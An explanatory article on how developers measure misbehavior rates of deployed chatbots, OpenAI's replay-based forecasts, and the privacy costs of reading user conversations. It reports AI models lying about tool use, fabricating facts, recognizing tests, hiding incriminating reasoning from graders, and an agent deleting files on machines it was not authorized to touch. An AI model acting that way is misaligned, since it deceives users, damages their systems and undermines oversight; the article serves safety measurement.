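# Measuring how often deployed AI models misbehave while keeping user conversations private

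## What is a misbehavior rate, and why is measuring it a privacy problem?

A misbehavior rate is the share of an AI model's responses, conversations or users that involve a defined behavior its developer does not want. Examples include lying about having searched the web, inventing a fact, and helping with a crime. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate replies. Developers want misbehavior rates to decide whether a new model is fit for release, and regulators want them in order to check developers' claims.

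The most direct evidence of misbehavior is production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with a deployed model. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal trouble, so counting misbehavior requires a person or program to examine text that users did not intend others to read.

### Numerator, denominator and unit

The numerator of the rate is the number of cases of the behavior. Counting them takes a written definition and a grader, which is a model or rule that labels each response as showing the behavior or not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks 20 behaviors this way. Its category "lying about tools" covers responses that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result. "Fabricated facts" covers responses that present information as true although the model's own written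 reasoning indicates that it is not. This definition excludes false statements that the model gives no sign of doubting, so the 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns that the team measured for GPT-5.4 are not a rate of factual error.

The denominator of a misbehavior rate is everything that could have counted as misbehavior. Williams and colleagues sample turns (one user message and the reply to it) uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and grade only the last reply in each sample. They exclude users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, temporary chats, employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. If the rate in the remaining traffic is 10 per 100,000 turns, the rate in a law firm's Enterprise account may be higher or lower, and readers cannot tell which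 from the published figure.

The unit is what the rate counts: turns, conversations or users. The same behavior can look negligible in one unit and common in another. Take a misbehavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and a user who has 50 turns a week. If the turns are independent, the chance that this user meets the behavior at least once in the week is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. That is one user in 200, and on a service with 100 million such users it comes to half a million people a week. The same arithmetic turns 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns into roughly 15% of users.

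Independence is a strong assumption, however, because some users repeatedly ask for forbidden content and models are more likely to make things up on some topics. In the extreme case, one user in 10,000 encounters the misbehavior in every turn and nobody else encounters it. The rate per turn is still 10 per 100,000, but the weekly share of affected users is 0.01%, fifty times lower than before. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a developer has to link each user's turns, but the account identifier needed to do so is among the first things a privacy-minded developer removes.

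### Why test suites cannot supply the rate

Developers already run models through large sets of test prompts before release, which involves no private conversations at the time of testing. But the people who build these sets deliberately choose hard prompts. One of OpenAI's sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared its results for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later measured in production.

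| Behavior (GPT-5.4) | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Incidents per 100,000 real turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the test figures into real rates. The test figure is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, and it is zero for two behaviors that do occur. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe replies about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test prompts, while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. A test suite also covers only the behaviors that someone thought to test.

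A separate problem is that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would for a real user, or worse, because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. OpenAI also found its own tests far easier to recognize than ChatGPT traffic.

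Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result is something like an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found supporting evidence inside the models. A simple classifier that read internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Neither result establishes that the models act on the difference.

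Some test suites are harder for models to recognize as tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam states outright that it is being tested, in test suites and in deployment traffic. The two levels are similar, except on prompts that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Stated awareness is a weak measure, since a model may recognize a test without saying so. Even if no model could recognize a suite, its prompts would still be selected, so its failure percentage would not be a rate for ordinary use.

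Test suites are still useful for very rare and very severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method, which replays real conversations, cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The rates of more common behaviors have to be measured on real conversations or something very close to them.

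### What can go wrong for the user

The most obvious harm is that a stranger reads the conversation. Automatic graders reduce the need for human readers but do not eliminate it, because someone has to check that the grader labels correctly. Two ChatGPT users allege in a lawsuit that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has established this. In a privacy suit, OpenAI argued that its terms tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as reported in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That kind of consent may satisfy a court, but the reading is just as intrusive for a user who never read the terms.

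The usual remedy is de-identification, which removes names and account links but leaves the content in place. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes how, in 1997, Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of Massachusetts governor William Weld by matching de-identified state records against public voter rolls, using only sex, ZIP code and date of birth. She later found that those three facts single out 87% of the US population. A conversation can contain far more than three such facts, as when a user pastes in a résumé or describes a quarrel at a named workplace.

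Stored logs can also leave the developer's hands through theft or a court order. In the largest known example, a copyright suit by The New York Times and other plaintiffs against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on November 7, 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she concluded that the company had not shown a risk to users, given de-identification and a protective order limiting use of the data.

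OpenAI (2025) then objected in a brief that cites Paul Ohm's 2010 law review article on the "surprising failure of anonymization", an awkward citation because OpenAI relies on de-identification in its own measurements of misbehavior. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). Wang had also rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). On March 9, 2026, she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). Police and private litigants also seek individual users' chats, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become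 Evidence in Court* (2026), and they can make the same demands for logs kept to count misbehavior.

The remaining harm can occur without any access to conversations. Suppose a developer publishes, for each language, the number of users who received unsafe advice about self-harm in a given week, and the number for one small language is 4. Someone who already knows about three of these users, and knows that Maria is the only other person who could be in the count, learns that Maria received such advice. Larger tables can also reveal information about individuals. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, cite an earlier result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showing that when a database answers too many counting questions too accurately, an attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct most of the records.

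### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed a defense called k-anonymity in 2002. A table is k-anonymous if every record in it shares its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 other records. These are attributes that an outsider could plausibly know, such as sex, ZIP code and birth date. With k = 10, a neighbor who knows all three facts about Maria can't narrow her down to fewer than ten records. To make a table k-anonymous, the publisher blurs the attributes (for example, by giving a birth year instead of a birth date) or drops the records that still stand out.

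k-anonymity does not protect Maria's diagnosis if all ten records share it, because the neighbor can then learn it without finding her row. Someone who combines two 10-anonymous tables can also sometimes single her out. Dwork and colleagues object more generally that k-anonymity describes the form of a table and does not directly capture what an observer can learn from it. Conversations are a further problem because any phrase may be an identifying attribute. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a looser form of k-anonymity in Anthropic's analysis tool Clio, which summarizes conversations in groups and releases only the large groups. They find Clio's exact guarantee hard to state because it depends on how well a language model follows instructions to leave out personal details.

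### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues started in 2006 from a different place, and defined privacy as a property of the procedure that produces the published result. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as "count the affected users and add a random number". Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. In the form now in common use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

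Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

The original definition has δ = 0. The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped. This means the developer must be almost equally likely to publish any given result whether or not Maria used the service.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With exact counts, the result 4 is certain if Maria's data is present and impossible if it is absent, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality. If the developer adds noise with ε = 1, a result that would appear 10% of the time without Maria's data can appear at most 27% of the time with it, because e¹ is about 2.7. An observer who began with even odds on whether she was in the count can become at most 73% confident that she was. With ε = 0.1 that limit is about 52%, and with ε = 5 it is above 99%. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up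 to 1 give strong protection in most cases, while many real systems use values between 1 and 20, where the benefit depends heavily on the situation.

Epsilons add up over repeated releases about the same people. If a developer publishes 20 misbehavior rates every week at ε = 0.1 each, the total for a user whose data enters all of them grows by 2 a week, or 104 a year, by simple addition. Refined accounting methods give smaller totals, but these still grow, so developers set a cap on the total, called a privacy budget.

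Delta (δ) is an allowance for the inequality to fail. Near and Darais show that a procedure that publishes the full data of one person chosen at random from n people still qualifies if δ is larger than 1/n. For a dataset of a million users, δ must therefore be far below one in a million for the guarantee to mean much.

The privacy unit is whatever the two datasets differ by, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than ε. If the unit is one turn, the guarantee hides any one of Maria's messages but not the fact that she wrote about self-harm every night for a month. Liu and colleagues use one conversation as the unit. For a user with 30 conversations and ε = 1, the limit on what her whole history can reveal is e³⁰, or about ten trillion to one, which is too high to protect her in practice. Making the user the unit protects the whole history, but it requires more noise or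 a cap on how much each user can contribute.

Differential privacy limits only what Maria's own data adds to what others can learn about her, so they can still draw conclusions about her from other people's data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a smoker. A study that links smoking to lung disease lets others infer that the smoker is at risk, but they would infer the same if she had not taken part.

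### Where protection can act

A developer can apply privacy protection when it publishes results, on the user's device, or during the computation in between. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) similarly distinguishes central, local and distributed models of trust.

In the central model, the developer holds the raw conversations, counts the misbehavior and adds noise to the totals before release. This protects Maria against readers of the published table, but not against staff who read chats, thieves or court orders. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely. Small counts are also a difficulty here, because noise that barely changes a count in the millions can hide a count of four. When the US standards agency NIST issued the final version of the guidelines in March 2025, their co-author Gary Howarth said that small groups stand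 out more and may need more noise to protect them.

In the local model, each device randomizes its own report before sending it, for instance by answering a yes-or-no question falsely some of the time. The developer never holds the original answers, so a thief or a court can obtain only the noisy ones. The totals become much less accurate because every report contains noise. Most chatbots also run on the developer's servers, so the conversation is already there by the time a device reports on it. Randomizing the report protects little if the server keeps the text.

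Protection during the computation aims to let the developer learn a total without seeing the individual records behind it. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of many encrypted reports. A trusted execution environment uses a sealed area of a processor to run known code on data that the machine's operator is not meant to read. Both prevent staff from reading individual records, provided that the cryptography or hardware is not broken and no other copy of the conversations exists. But the total is exact unless the system also adds noise, and an exact count of 4 exposes Maria just as before.

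## How do developers measure misbehavior in real conversations today?

OpenAI measures misbehavior in ChatGPT by drawing a random sample of conversations, removing identifying details with software, and having another model grade the replies. This gives a rate of misbehavior only for models that people already use. In June 2026, the company published Deployment Simulation, a method that applies the same graders to a model before its release.

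### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while most people are still using GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 traffic and delete everything that comes after each one in its conversation. The remaining text, called a prefix, includes GPT-5.2's earlier replies. For example, if someone asked for a recipe, complained about it and then asked how many calories it had, the prefix might end with the question about calories.

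GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT as closely as the team can manage. The resulting conversation is partly artificial, because a user who had been talking to GPT-5.4 from the start might have asked something else. But in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

An automated audit next searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the team's list. The team adds the important ones as categories and settles on a written grading instruction for each category. Of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study, eleven concern unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it is not. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.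 For the other nine categories, it also read the candidate model's written reasoning. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the grader flags in it.

After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. For GPT-5.4, it used conversations from 7 to 21 days after release.

The whole study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The exclusions described above apply to all of them. Software de-identified the conversations before any evaluation, and the team published only aggregate rates and comparisons. None of these measures keeps the text from OpenAI, and the paper does not mention adding noise to the published rates.

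### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 combinations of behavior and model release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000.

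The correlation between forecast and observed rates is less impressive than it looks, because rates vary widely between behaviors (from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4) and most behaviors occur at broadly similar rates from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

For a release decision, it is more useful to test whether the method can predict if a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested this on forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts, the set of deliberately hard prompts, did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases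 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and they come from three releases of one company's models, but the advantage over hard prompts is large.

The team also publicly registered its hypotheses for GPT-5.4 in advance. It filed a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed its final forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21.

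One hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, namely that each behavior stays as common as it was with the previous model. The scoring rule penalizes a forecast for making the observed count surprising. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

and a lower penalty is better. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in the registered test). The study thus gives no support to the hypothesis.

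| Behavior (incidents per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common behaviors dominate the average. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would become half as frequent, but they became more frequent. It predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would come out ahead on average, and without lying about tools, it would trail by more than twice as much. A result that depends so heavily on single categories is weak evidence about the next model.

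Williams and colleagues attribute the result to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 among the rest. This is a fair defense, because developers mainly want warning of large changes. But before release they do not know which behaviors will change, so they do not know which forecasts to trust.

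The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). This result is not a confirmed prediction either, because the team found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Another correction also made the team's own method look less favorable by comparison. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old-rate forecast look much worse than it was.

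### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Chance cannot explain the difference, because in a sample of 200,000 conversations the forecast rate would produce about three cases and the observed rate about 70.

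To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real traffic. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

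The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same simulated environment on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the effect of changes in users' requests. In the second ratio, only the environment differs. If new requests double a rate and a flawed environment halves it, the forecast will be accurate only because the two effects cancel out.

For the worst forecasts, including calculator hacking, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since addressed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. But the simulation was also least reliable for a behavior that depends on a tool.

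Real rates also change while the same model is in service. For the median category, rates varied more between weeks within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Users' requests may not be the only cause, because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during these periods. The finding still suggests drawing prefixes from the latest weeks, rather than from a longer period as the study did.

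Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit for unlisted behaviors works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that release. For GPT-5.4, the team had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. The threshold is based on the sample size of 700,000 conversations, in which a behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are up to ten such behaviors, the risk of missing one rises to as much as 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behavior that appears at least 10 times, and finding one fairly common behavior in retrospect is weak evidence for that.

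### Whether the model can recognize the replay

A simulation is of little use if the candidate model can tell it from real use and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or ordinary traffic. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional evaluations, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests.

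Much of that contrast comes from the format. The traditional evaluations included competition mathematics and programming exercises, and the classifier's reasoning often cited exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. In the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Real conversations contain few such cues, so the two figures, 5.38% and 5.12%, are roughly as close as one would expect if the new reply adds no sign of a test.

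The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% of evaluations designed to reveal scheming and 76% of those designed to reveal cheating on tasks. Explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test were rarer, at 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the simulation. These results suggest that replayed chats resemble ordinary use far more closely than purpose-built tests do.

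### Rates in system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), released in April, estimates the rate of harassment at 0.056% of turns, or 56 per 100,000. This figure covers what the model itself writes. ChatGPT has further safeguards that can block or change a reply, so OpenAI expects users to encounter a lower rate.

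Removing personal details from conversations can alter the measured misbehavior rate. In the same card, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI believes that its de-identification software may be causing false positives in this category, possibly to a different degree for each model. Perhaps a grader that sees an edited conversation mistakes a detail in the reply for a fabrication because the original mention was removed.

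Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Most of the sixfold drop from 56 probably comes from a change in measurement. OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation in the meantime, and when it ran both models through the new version, it found no significant change in harassment.

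Comparing two simulations this way is sensible because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. By this comparison, sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the deceptive behaviors, misrepresenting completed work fell by about 30% and concealing uncertainty fell by 10%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories at once. If there were no real change in any of 20 independent comparisons, up to about two would still pass this test by luck.

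The card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviors. These figures test the simulation but not the forecasts. Because the simulation had changed, OpenAI could not fairly compare its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. Outsiders need that comparison to know whether the forecasts were right, and the company says it will prioritize such checks for future cards.

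### Coding agents

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to replay than a chat. A single task can involve hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the state of an outside system, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator receives the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tries to identify the real transcript in a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

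The study replayed about 120,000 tasks, all from OpenAI employees. To replay customers' tasks, OpenAI would need a copy of each customer's code as it was at the time of the request, and that code is often more confidential than a chat.

Graders in this setting assign a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI put the level 3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. In one case, a user authorized deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and wiped files on them.

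OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 employee tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Sol's rate cannot be reliably compared with the 0.01% reported for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had revised its severity levels and increased the number of tracked categories from 6 to 11.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is sounder because both models faced the same tasks and graders, but there is still reason to doubt that Astra is really twice as safe. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so stated awareness does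 not explain the gap, though unstated awareness might.

The other reason for doubt is that the graders judge misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the decline in flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that has become harder to see. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning, so this is less of a concern for deleted data than for subtle deception.

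### User behavior and model behavior

Some widely reported figures measure what users do rather than how often the model fails. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment when they use ChatGPT. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) points out that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this comes to over a million people a week. The estimate includes these users regardless of how well ChatGPT responded to them.

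| Subject | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Reduction in non-compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

Only the last column concerns the model. It gives OpenAI's estimates of how much less often replies fell short of its guidelines after an update to GPT-5, but the post does not give the rates before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The post does give absolute scores on test conversations. On the mental health test, for example, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

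What counts as a failure here is uncertain. When psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop.

Later figures supply some of the missing absolute rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured unsafe replies on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs in 5.2, and replies that encourage emotional dependence in 32.1. Dividing these rates by the share of messages in which users show signs of trouble is not a reliable way to find how often the model fails the people most at risk. The result is about 7% for self-harm (3.7 out of 50) but more than 100% for emotional dependence (32.1 out of 30).

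Dividing these figures does not give a meaningful failure rate for people in distress, because they come from different periods, models and groups of users, and because a model can encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it. A meaningful rate requires a single sample in which graders label both the user's message and the reply. To build that sample, developers have to single out the conversations that users would least like others to read.

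## How wrong can a rare rate be before any privacy protection is added?

A developer who adds no privacy protection can still publish a misbehavior rate that is wrong by a factor of ten, such as 100 per 100,000 turns when the true rate is 10 per 100,000. The sample may contain too few cases, the grader may mislabel replies, and some of the traffic may never enter the sample. How much privacy noise matters depends on the size of these errors.

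### Sampling error

If a developer grades n randomly chosen turns and the true rate is θ, the expected number of cases is nθ. The actual count varies from sample to sample, and for rare, independent events its standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from nθ) is about √(nθ).

| Turns graded | Expected cases | Standard deviation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
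| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3% |

If the true rate is 10 cases per 100,000 turns and a developer grades 100,000 turns, the count will nearly always fall between 4 and 17. Comparing two models is harder. If the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 and the developer grades 100,000 turns from each model, the expected difference is 10 cases, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The developer has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant increase.

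Small groups have the same problem even in large samples. If 1% of the roughly 700,000 conversations in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 were in a particular language, that group would contain 7,000 conversations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases among them would be 0.7, and there would be about a 50% chance of finding none.

A count of 10 has an error of about 3.2 before any privacy noise is added. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise that error only to 3.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would raise it to 10.5.

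The true rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no cases. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no cases in n turns is (1 − θ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nθ), which falls to 5% when nθ is about 3. So if a developer finds no cases in 100,000 turns, a true rate of up to about 3 per 100,000 is still plausible. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a reported volume of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a rate of 3 per 100,000 would mean 75,000 cases a day.

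Zero counts also make it impossible to calculate the factor by which a forecast was wrong. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate from K cases in N turns as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so zero cases in 100,000 turns becomes about 0.5 per 100,000. This convention is reasonable, but the true rate could be six times this estimate, or zero.

Random sampling usually misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a developer would need to sample about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

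### Oversampling risky conversations

Stratified sampling lets a developer find more cases with the same amount of grading. The developer divides the traffic into groups, samples more heavily from the groups where cases are most likely, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 10 million turns contain 1,000 cases. A quick classifier marks 100,000 turns as high-risk, and these contain 800 of the cases. The developer grades 50,000 turns from each group and finds about 400 cases in the high-risk group and about one in the low-risk group. Each high-risk case counts twice because the developer graded half of that group, and the low-risk case counts 198 times because the developer graded one in every 198 turns there. The estimate is 2 × 400 + 198 × 1 = 998.

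The developer now has 400 cases to study instead of the 10 that a random sample of 100,000 turns would contain, but the error in the estimated rate falls only from 32% to 20%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the low-risk group, which contains the cases that the classifier misses. If the sample from that group contains no cases, which happens 36% of the time, the estimate is about 800, and if it contains two, the estimate is about 1,200.

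Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that gives each post a selection probability proportional to its views times a risk score. For turns, which each count once, the matching estimate would be

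θ̂ = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if turn i shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is its selection probability. Because of the division by pᵢ, a bad risk score makes the estimate noisier without systematically pushing it up or down. This works only if every turn has some chance of selection, so Pinterest adds a small constant to each score.

In production, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, multiplying by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights.

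Stratified sampling creates a privacy problem because software has to score every conversation before the developer can know which ones to oversample. A random sample of 100,000 turns leaves the other 9.9 million unread, whereas the stratified sample above requires running a classifier on all 10 million. Pinterest already had risk scores from its moderation systems, and its users mostly post things for others to see. A chatbot developer may also run safety classifiers on all traffic, but a stored score that marks a conversation as probably about suicide is itself sensitive information.

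Williams and colleagues leave stratified sampling to future versions of their method. OpenAI has since described LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluations.

Developers can also oversample the model's replies instead of users' conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

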